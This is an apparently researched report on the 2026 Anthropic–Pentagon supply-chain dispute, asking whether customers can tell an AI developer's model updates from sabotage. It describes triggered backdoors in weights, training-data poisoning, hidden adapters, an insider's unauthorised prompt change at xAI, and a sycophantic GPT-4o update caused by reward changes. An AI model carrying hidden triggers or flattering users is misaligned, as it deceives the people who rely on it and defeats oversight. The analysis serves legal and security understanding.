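# Can military customers tell a developer's model updates from sabotage?

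## Background: the Pentagon's sabotage claim and the terms it needs

On 17 March 2026 the US Department of War (DoW), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, told a federal court in California that Anthropic could interfere with the software it supplies to the armed forces. Anthropic is the American company that develops Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. Government lawyers wrote that the company could "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if it felt that its "red lines" were at stake. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reproduces the passage. Frenkel (2026), in *U.S. says Anthropic is an ‘unacceptable’ national security risk*, summed up the worry as the risk that a startup would put its own interests before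 the country's in wartime.

The claim is about Anthropic, but any developer that supplies an AI model also trains its successors, and each successor behaves somewhat differently from the last, usually on purpose. The customer has to judge whether a difference is an ordinary result of retraining or was put there to do harm. DoW conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). What is true of checking Anthropic's updates is therefore largely true of checking its competitors' updates.

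### Weights, versions and hidden behaviour

A large language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers that determine the output together with the software that runs them. The developer sets the weights through training. A computer runs the model over a huge collection of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training push the model towards the kinds of answers the developer wants. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and has also disabled its ability to perform specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, as the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

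Training sets a model's weights, so reading them does not reveal what the model will do in a given situation. This is what "black box" means here, and it causes most of the difficulty in telling updates from sabotage. An engineer comparing two releases of ordinary software can look at the lines that changed, but two sets of weights may differ in nearly every number, and a list of those differences does little to help predict behaviour.

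A version is one fixed set of weights that the developer delivers and the customer approves as a unit. A computer runs it by loading the weights into memory and combining them arithmetically with the user's prompt to produce the answer piece by piece. Running a model does not change its weights, so a version does not learn from its users or wear out. It may still answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks among likely next words partly at random.

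An update is any change by the developer that alters what users get. The developer may release a new version of the model, or may keep the same weights and change the standing instructions sent with every prompt, the software that serves the model, or the filters around it. One common filter is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that scores or blocks prompts and answers.

A refusal is when a model declines a task. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial edition of Claude rather than Claude Gov, the edition for national security customers. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. A refusal is a nuisance, and could be much worse in combat, but the user can see it. Sabotage is a deliberate, concealed change meant to make the system fail or act against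 its user. A sabotaged model might still answer every question but answer some of them badly.

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might write sound computer code for months but insert a flaw whenever the prompt names a certain ship. In computer security, the word has an older meaning, a secret way into a running machine. Both meanings turn up in the Anthropic case. DoW warned of a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", while the California court wrote of "backdoor access" to technology already in use. An inspector would look for the two kinds of backdoor in different places. "Remote access" is the clearer name for a secret way into a machine.

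The military uses Claude partly on classified networks, which governments keep separate from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance. Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable ones, to deploy on such networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The separation makes it hard for a developer to access a running model, see what users are doing with it, or investigate a complaint. It does not protect against anything harmful that is already in a version when the customer brings it onto the network.

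### How the dispute reached two courts

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and DoW has used Claude Gov since March 2025. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every DoW contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits in its usage policy but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and strike a target on its own. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", but it declined. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was directing DoW to designate the company a supply chain risk.

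The formal designations date from 3 March and rest on two statutes. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) defines supply chain risk by what "an adversary" may do to a national security system. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers what "any person" may do. Anthropic received a designation letter on 4 March, as its chief executive confirmed in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The written determination under section 4713 did not reach the company until 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic had already filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit.

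The two cases had opposite outcomes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its challenge to the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. DoW may therefore continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contract work (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

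On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

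### Interference with a running model, or a poisoned new one

DoW's sentence of 17 March expresses two fears. One is that Anthropic could switch off or change a model while soldiers depend on it. The other is that Anthropic could train something harmful into a new version and deliver it as an ordinary update, which DoW would install itself.

The filing's phrase "before or during" operations blurs the difference between interfering with a running model and planting a backdoor, because it does not separate the time of the tampering from the time of the harm. To interfere with a running model, someone needs a connection to the machine and has to act at or near the time of the operation. But someone can plant a backdoor months earlier, and the model would then fail during the operation without anyone touching the system again.

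The two fears also require different evidence. Whether a developer can reach a running model depends on networks, passwords and who administers the computers, and the customer's own engineers can largely determine this. Their findings don't help with a poisoned version, because a backdoor in the weights will run even on a perfectly isolated machine. For the second fear, the customer has to find out something about the contents of the version, or about the people and the process that produced it.

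DoW had raised both fears from the beginning but had not given them equal weight. The designation under section 3252 was based on a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The California court read the memorandum as mainly concerned with live interference, in which Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The court called it a secondary concern that new models might contain an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that DoW would find hard to detect. The government's filing of 17 March, the date of Michael's first declaration in the lawsuit, combined the two concerns.

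Anthropic replied with sworn declarations that it has no means of reaching a deployed model, and DoW did not rebut them. In the passage that the court cites by date from his second declaration, of 24 March, Michael explains his earlier charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He wrote that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders had said DoW would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. This complaint is about having to ask permission rather than about secret tampering, so the passage does not mark the turn from one fear to the other.

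By the time both sides asked for a final judgment, DoW was defending only the second fear. In one filing at that stage, the government argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", without DoW's knowledge or consent, to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. The phrase "before or during" had become "in advance", and much of the argument now depended on the word "surreptitiously". The government also gave up the claim about deployed models in the Washington case, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit found Anthropic's control over training and updates sufficient without it.

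Judge Lin treated the change as a concession that the first fear was "entirely unfounded". The facts about access came from Anthropic's own executives, and DoW chose not to dispute them. That makes her conclusion hard to fault legally but a little strong as a technical claim.

The second fear is better founded than the word "concession" suggests. A company that trains the next version of a model has the opportunity to sabotage it, whether or not it can alter the old one. The open questions are whether Anthropic would do so and whether DoW would notice. The California court found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to. Anthropic also offered evidence that DoW's tests of each new model would catch a planted vulnerability, and DoW offered no evidence to the contrary. That was enough to decide the point in court, but it does not establish how much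 such tests can find.

### Who the saboteur might be

The dispute is about sabotage by the company itself, in which its leadership would secretly decide to make the model fail at certain tasks. Such a company would control nearly everything the customer might want to examine, from the training data to the written description of what changed. Its assurances would be weak evidence, because an honest developer would give the same ones.

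An insider is an employee, or someone with an employee's access, who alters a version without the company's knowledge, perhaps for a foreign government. DoW has also flagged Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, including workers from China, as an adversarial risk, and Anthropic pointed to its cleared personnel in reply. This account comes from Particle News, a news aggregator, so the details warrant some caution. An insider has to hide from colleagues as well as from the customer, so the company's internal logs and reviews are some of the best evidence available, though they would be suspect if the company itself were the culprit.

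An outsider can sabotage a model through its training data. Developers train their models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. A hostile intelligence service could plant documents written to make a model trained on them behave in a particular way when it encounters a trigger. This saboteur has the least control of the three, since the developer may filter the documents out or dilute their effect. But the developer might pass on the sabotaged model in good faith. Hostile outsiders are also closest to the threat that the older of the two statutes was meant to address. DoW's 2012 instructions for applying the predecessor of section 3252 referred to sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

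All of this can look the same to the customer. Finding a planted trigger does not reveal who planted it, and a new version can also behave badly without sabotage. The California court noted among its undisputed facts that language models sometimes depart from what their trainers intended, so a harmful answer from a new version is not by itself evidence that anyone intended it.

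## How a developer can change a model's behaviour after delivery

After a customer has approved a model, its developer may still have seven ways to change what users get from it. The developer can replace the weights or train them further. It can leave the weights alone and change the standing instructions, the safeguard classifiers, the routing of prompts between models, or the software that runs the model. It can also withdraw the model. Each is an update channel, a route by which a change reaches a model already in use. Which channels the developer can use depends mostly on who runs the computers. OpenAI controls all seven in ChatGPT, its public chatbot, but a developer that hands its weights to an isolated military network may be unable to use any of them without the customer's help.

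### Changing the weights

To replace a model, the developer trains a new version and delivers its weights as a set of files, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes. The operator then replaces the old files with these. Since the weights affect every answer, any behaviour may change, including behaviour that nobody meant to change. Training often takes weeks or months, but the swap may take only hours on a commercial service. The swap takes longer on a classified network, because someone has to transfer the files onto it and DoW tests each new model before approving it.

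A customer that holds the model's files can easily tell whether they have changed. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. The hash doesn't show how the new version will behave. A customer that rents the model over the internet can't run this check because it never sees the files. It also can't rely on the product name, which the developer may keep through several sets of weights.

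On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o under the same name. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. In a post-mortem a week later, OpenAI blamed several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought these changes had weakened another reward that had limited flattery. It admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

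Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders could see the behaviour, but they cannot check OpenAI's explanation of the cause because they have neither the weights nor the training records. OpenAI needed two days of public use to conclude that its own update was bad, even with its reputation at stake. An intelligence analyst might take longer to notice this kind of fault than to notice a refusal, because the model keeps answering and the answers are agreeable.

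Fine-tuning is further training of an existing version on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand sample answers to military questions. Developers use it to add a skill, change the tone or remove a refusal, and it may take hours rather than months. It can produce a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file called an adapter. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the model's large grids of numbers stay fixed. For each grid W that the developer wants to adjust, training produces two thin grids, B and A, and the software adds their product to the original:

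W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 needs 8,192 × 16 numbers for B and the same for A, about 262,000 in all, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W. The adapter's effect on behaviour can be far out of proportion to its size.

An adapter kept as a separate file leaves the original files and their hashes unchanged. A customer that checks only those hashes will miss the adapter, so the list of approved files has to include any adapters. Customers sometimes fine-tune the model themselves, and a later change in behaviour may come from that.

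DoW's remaining complaint about Anthropic mostly concerns training. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who wrote the risk memorandum, told CNBC that he objected to a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. The D.C. Circuit's majority similarly wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Restrictions trained into the weights are copied with the model files onto any network, however isolated, but a filter on the developer's own servers is not.

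### Changing what surrounds the weights

The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the serving software places before the user's message. They may define the model's role, the tools it can use and the subjects it should avoid. The model processes them as part of its input, so new wording can take effect in the next conversation without changing the weights. The operator's records may show who edited the text and when, but a customer renting the service often cannot see the text or the records.

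Instructions can also be conditional. An instruction to give misleading answers about a certain port would act as a backdoor triggered by the port's name. A developer could write it in a minute, without retraining the model.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

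This is the simplest form of insider threat, although only xAI has described what happened inside the company. Users caught the change within hours because it was crude. A change tied to a rare trigger might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders only if they can also confirm that the running system uses the published text.

A safeguard classifier might score each prompt for how likely it is to concern building a weapon. The operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the answer, alerts a person or just records the score. Changing the threshold takes minutes and retraining the classifier may take days, but neither changes the main model. If the operator lowers a blocking threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the system will start blocking answers to prompts that score between those values. Anyone allowed to read the classifier's log could see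 this clearly.

When an answer is missing, the user may not know whether a classifier blocked it or the model declined to give one. Both can happen with the commercial edition of Claude, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not specify which caused the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The difference would matter to an engineer trying to repair the system, because changing a filter may be quick, while removing a trained refusal usually requires more training or at least different instructions.

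Routing software decides which model answers each prompt. An operator may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a larger one, or send prompts on sensitive topics to a model with tighter restrictions. OpenAI added such a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Changes to the routing rules take effect almost immediately, and users may notice only that some answers have become shorter, slower or worse. The operator's logs should record which model handled each prompt. Without access to them, a customer could test and approve one model and then unknowingly get some answers from another.

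The serving software loads the weights, performs the arithmetic and picks the words. It may also shorten long documents before the model processes them, or connect the model to search engines and other tools. Engineers change it frequently to make answers faster or cheaper, for instance by rounding the weights to fewer digits. Most of these changes have little effect on the answers, but a bug can make the model perform noticeably worse even though the approved weights are the same. The operator can log the software's version number and hash to give an investigator a starting point.

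Remote access would also have to come through software, because weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection on their own. Some older file formats for weights can carry executable code, so careful operators use formats that hold only data. A model with access to tools can send messages or run commands, but only through software connected to it. An engineer looking for a secret way into the machine would therefore examine the serving software, the tools and the user accounts.

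Finally, a developer can withdraw the model. It can close an account or cancel a digital key on its own service in seconds, and every later request fails. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Withdrawal is obvious to the customer because the model stops working. An isolated network protects against cancellation from outside, but software with a built-in expiry date could still shut down. The customer's engineers can look for such a date in the licence terms and the serving software.

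### Who can operate each channel

Customers generally use a model in one of three ways. They can send prompts to the developer's service, where the developer controls the machines. They can use a government cloud run by a third party, usually a cloud company or a defence contractor that has received a copy of the model. Or they can run the weights on a network they control. The table shows who usually holds each power in each case, although a contract can move any of these powers from one party to another.

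| Channel | Developer's own service | Government cloud run by a third party | Network the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Developer | Developer supplies them; the cloud operator or customer installs them | Developer supplies them; the customer or its contractor installs them |
| Added fine-tuning | Developer, and the customer if the service allows it | Developer supplies the result; the customer may add its own if the platform allows it | Customer, if it has the tools and the licence; otherwise developer supplies the result |
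| Standing instructions | Developer; the customer can often add its own | Cloud operator and customer | Customer or its contractor |
| Safeguard classifiers | Developer | Whoever the contract puts in charge, which may be the developer | Customer or its contractor |
| Routing between models | Developer | Cloud operator or customer | Customer or its contractor |
| Serving software | Developer | Cloud operator, sometimes using the developer's code | Customer or its contractor, sometimes using the developer's code |
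| Withdrawal of access | Developer, at once | Cloud operator, at once; developer through its contract with the operator | Customer; the developer can only refuse to supply later versions, unless the software has an expiry date |

The third-party cloud is the hardest of the three to describe in general. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its commercial service for renting models, Amazon copies each supplier's model into accounts the supplier cannot enter, so the supplier sees neither prompts nor logs. Another cloud contract might let the developer keep running its own filters. To know which arrangement it has, a customer needs to find out who has administrator access to each part of the system.

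An armed force may also use the same model in several ways at once. Defence contractors build products with Claude and use it in their own work, and the California court described some of them as relying on "Claude-integrated APIs". An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. If those requests go to Anthropic's own service, the company could change the model behind a contractor's product even though it could not change the copy on a classified network. The court's findings about access concern models deployed on DoW's systems, so they do not establish what a supplier can do to a model that a contractor uses.

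### What the Anthropic case establishes about access

The fullest public evidence about Claude Gov comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's Head of Public Sector. According to the California court's account, a deployed model is static and cannot "degrade or change" on its own. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment, or see DoW's prompts. If DoW wants different weights, Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one after testing and approval.

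Ramasamy's evidence also covers the classifiers. The commercial edition has safeguards that can intervene when they detect what Anthropic regards as harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block an answer or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit adds that the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" on the deployed system. Anthropic therefore relied on the contract to enforce its ban on certain uses, because it had no technical means of doing so and could not directly see how DoW used the model.

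If these statements are accurate, Anthropic has almost no way to act alone on a deployed model. It can still deliver new weights, including weights that it has fine-tuned. Ramasamy says that Claude cannot be "updated" like conventional software, and a new set of weights does replace the old set in full. But the developer need not train the new set from scratch, since a few days of fine-tuning can produce it. The customer's approval step is therefore the same whether the change to the model is large or small, and developers now make such changes often. Whitford (2026) reports in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* that DoW defended the designation in May 2026 by citing the opaque and fast-paced refinement of models and the breakdown of trust.

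The evidence comes from an interested party, and neither side appears to have given the California court an independent inspection of the system. It is still stronger than an ordinary company assurance, because Ramasamy gave it under oath, the government did not contradict it with evidence about DoW's own systems, and government lawyers relied on his description of the testing when it suited their argument. DoW's own engineers could also have checked much of it. The court found that the file DoW had compiled to justify the designation contained nothing about how the technology worked.

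Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This is wrong for a deployed version, because running a model does not train it. The model may become outdated as the world changes, and its answers may worsen if someone alters the instructions or the serving software, but neither changes the weights. Anthropic could train the model on new data, but that would produce a new version to deliver. Michael's warning makes sense if he meant successive versions, in which case "drift" is another name for the risk of updates.

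His warning about "backdoors" is also ambiguous. If he meant remote access, Ramasamy's evidence directly rebuts the claim, and the California court found nothing in DoW's file to explain the technical means by which Anthropic could gain access. He may instead have meant behaviour hidden in the weights, which that evidence does not address, though the court observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

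The argument about live access continued after March. The D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain how Claude operates after deployment, and Michael submitted another declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before delivery and "continue to affect the functioning" of them afterwards. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or "remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a DoW system to modify a running model.

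In its brief, Anthropic rules out "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes", which leaves room for changes that DoW knows about and permits. Michael's declaration had mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances, and the company answered that only DoW could give them access, for DoW's purposes and under its supervision. An engineer with that access could use whichever channels their account allowed, but the brief gives no details of what those accounts permitted. This is a much narrower risk than a hidden connection to the company's headquarters, and the customer can limit it with ordinary measures such as temporary accounts and a second person to approve each change. But misuse of a legitimate account by a disloyal engineer is one of the few ways someone from the developer could still alter a running system.

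It is also unclear whose machines store the weights and whose staff install a new version, since neither the California court's order nor Anthropic's brief identifies them. The court found that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to DoW or to a primary defence contractor. It also found that DoW has used Claude Gov through "Anthropic partner platforms", that cloud companies share in the testing, and that DoW controls when a new model goes into use. DoW may decide on an installation that a contractor then carries out.

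In November 2024, Anthropic, the defence software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would be able to use Claude within Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for secret material. If Claude Gov followed the same pattern, it would belong in the table's middle column, with a third party running the machines on the government's behalf. That is an inference, and arrangements may differ between agencies. Third-party hosting would affect an investigation, because the cloud company and the contractor would have their own logs, administrators and opportunities to tamper with the system. They might not be entirely independent of the developer either. Anthropic's disclosure statement to the D.C. Circuit lists Amazon Web Services and Google as holders of at least a tenth of its stock.

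### What OpenAI and other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with DoW for classified work at the end of February 2026, as DoW was breaking with Anthropic. The full contract is not public, but OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. It also says that it keeps discretion over its safeguards, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. According to OpenAI, this arrangement lets it verify for itself that DoW is respecting the agreed limits, which include bans on domestic mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons.

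If the description is accurate, OpenAI has more control over a running system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI can change a classifier while DoW is using the model, and a badly judged change could start blocking answers in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could not do this, according to its own sworn account. Control over a classifier that can block answers gives OpenAI a limited veto, although Hegseth had told Anthropic at the meeting on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" DoW, according to the California court's summary.

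DoW could reply that it had agreed to OpenAI's safeguards, whereas it feared secret changes from Anthropic. This distinction has some merit. Users would see a blocked answer, and a classifier that only blocks or passes answers cannot make the ones it passes worse, whereas poisoned weights could do so without anyone noticing. But the distinction depends on openness and trust. If DoW considered only what each developer is technically able to do, it should worry more about OpenAI interfering during an operation than about Anthropic doing so.

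Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information later published. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing DoW's business, so his opinion calls for some caution. If he was right, the safeguards would give OpenAI little power to prevent misuse or to obstruct DoW. How much control OpenAI has depends on what its classifiers can block, how quickly it can change them and whether DoW can override them.

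Less is clear about the other suppliers. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to "lift all guardrails" on their models for government users in unclassified settings. This account is secondhand, and it seems to conflict with OpenAI's own statement, although that statement concerns classified work. "Guardrails" can also mean several things. A supplier can lift a contractual restriction by changing the contract and can switch off a classifier in minutes, but refusals trained into the weights remain until someone trains or instructs the model differently. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell DoW that it had removed all its restrictions on use and still deliver a model that declined some lawful tasks.

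## Where legitimate updating ends: intent, disclosure and effect

When a model declines a lawful task, the customer has to decide whether the refusal comes from a policy, a fault or an attack. In the Anthropic dispute, some people have distinguished legitimate updates from sabotage by the developer's reason for the change, others by whether the developer told the customer, and others only by how the change affects a function the customer needs.

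Two federal courts saw no bad motive in Anthropic's conduct but reached opposite results, largely because they applied different tests. Judge Lin in California relied on intent and disclosure, while the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on effect.

### Three places to draw the line

Under an intent test, sabotage is a change that someone makes in order to harm the user. This is close to the everyday meaning of the word and excludes honest mistakes. But nobody can determine a motive by inspecting a model's weights, and a company can have several motives at once. Suppose a developer trains its next model to stop choosing human targets because its engineers think the model makes too many errors and want to protect people, perhaps including the customer's own soldiers. Under the intent test, this would not be sabotage, even if a commander lost the function halfway through a campaign.

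A disloyal employee may mean harm when the company does not, so the customer also has to find out who made the change before it can determine why.

Under a disclosure test, a developer may make any change it discloses to the customer before the customer approves the version. The customer can then reject the version, work around any missing function or buy from someone else. Documents can often settle whether the developer disclosed the change, which makes this test easier to apply than one based on motives.

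The more specific a disclosure is, the better it protects the customer. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a constitution. In evidence before the D.C. Circuit, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described the document as a set of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance and respecting privacy and political freedom. A customer who reads this learns that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, but not whether the next version will summarise an American's private messages for an intelligence analyst. Anthropic may not know either until it tests the version.

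A developer also can't disclose a fault it hasn't found. And disclosure doesn't make every change acceptable. A supplier that openly promised to switch off its product when war broke out would pass a disclosure test, but no armed force should buy from it.

Under an effect test, the customer compares what it could do before the update with what it can do afterwards. The customer doesn't need the developer's records or anyone's account of their motives, but the test can't distinguish attacks from honest mistakes or openly stated policies. Nearly every update also makes the model worse at something, so the result depends on which functions the customer regards as necessary.

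### The two statutory definitions

The two statutes that DoW used against Anthropic define supply chain risk in similar but not identical words. The table sets out the definitions that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit had to interpret.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
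| What they do it to | The design, integrity, production, operation or maintenance, among other aspects, of a national security system | The same aspects, and also the disposition or retirement, of covered information technology products |
| What results | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the products, or the information on them |

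Each list of actions ends in a catch-all, "or otherwise subvert" in one statute and "or otherwise manipulate" in the other. The two cases depended largely on these catch-alls, because DoW had no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything malicious. In ordinary English, "subvert" is a hostile word, while "manipulate" can be hostile or neutral, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a stiff shoulder.

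The lists of results differ in the same way. To "degrade" a system is to make it worse, but someone could "manipulate" its function without doing so. Read literally, section 4713 might therefore cover a change that most users would welcome.

Both statutes concern a risk that someone "may" act, so DoW doesn't have to wait for an attack. The wrongdoer can also be someone other than the supplier. A foreign intelligence service that planted documents in a developer's training data would be an adversary under section 3252 even if the developer didn't know. DoW could have built a case on that kind of infiltration, but in California it relied mainly on Anthropic's own conduct.

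Meeting the definition is only one condition for excluding a supplier. Under either statute, DoW must also determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's reading: covert acts

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War whose memorandum supported the designation, claimed that the contract terms alone were enough. He wrote that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the definition in section 3252.

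Judge Lin disagreed. She read the statute as targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had told DoW which two uses it would not allow and had argued about them for months, by email and in the press. She found this unrelated to the conduct Congress had in mind.

The statute's history supports Judge Lin. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left DoW's systems open to attack. The Senate report described the danger as counterfeit or malicious code and other defects that suppliers might introduce. Section 3252 also lets DoW skip its standard procedures for suspending or debarring a contractor. Judge Lin thought Congress had presumably allowed this because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors with no right to due process. That reasoning doesn't fit an American company negotiating a contract.

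DoW also argued that Anthropic's open hostility made secret sabotage more likely. This argument concerned the evidence, not the meaning of the statute, and Judge Lin thought DoW had not explained why one would make the other more likely. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that even with the greatest deference, DoW had no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular terms. If it did, the statute would place no real limit on the Secretary of War.

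The word "covert" does not appear in the definition. It reasonably summarizes how saboteurs usually behave, but hostility and secrecy don't always occur together. A company controlled by an enemy government might openly threaten to disable its products, and it would be strange if the threat took it outside the statute. The word "adversary" covers that case better than "covert" does. Anthropic's openness helped it mainly by making the company look like a difficult negotiating partner rather than an enemy.

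Under her reading, DoW can use section 3252 only if it has an articulable reason to think that a supplier, or someone acting through it, is hostile. That is a drawback for DoW, because a competent saboteur would try not to provide one. This is why Congress wrote the statute in terms of risk. But if the possibility of sabotage alone were enough, DoW could designate any company that supplies it with software.

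### The majority's reading: open training as manipulation

In Washington, Anthropic made much the same argument about section 4713. The company said Congress was worried about sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign technology, whereas Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined in the majority by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a company which deliberately trains a model to refuse is deliberately manipulating how it functions. Given Anthropic's restrictions, he called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

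Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole definition requires a bad motive. The majority answered that "manipulate", which appears in both of the definition's lists, does not always imply bad intent, according to the National Law Review. The judges accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported their view that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

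The majority therefore said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Judge Lin had reasonably concluded that Anthropic was not acting like one, but Section 4713 covers any person, and the majority read it as requiring no bad motive. Its ruling is compatible with the view that Anthropic has never sabotaged a model and never would.

To show that the risk mattered in practice, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left DoW unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. If motive is irrelevant, a refusal that was later fixed still shows that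 training can take away something the government wants.

This reasoning has a gap, because the refusals Anthropic is known to train into Claude, such as refusals to help make nuclear weapons, are not the ones DoW feared. They satisfy the majority's definition, but DoW was fighting over the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, which Judge Lin found to be purely contractual in its case. DoW would be hurt if Anthropic trained those limits into a later version of Claude, but whether the company would do so is a prediction. The majority seems to have recognised this when it wrote that DoW "reasonably feared" that Anthropic "might" manipulate Claude's design to block necessary functions.

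Anthropic also argued that it has no back door. In an April filing, it told the court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The majority thought this did not matter much because Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

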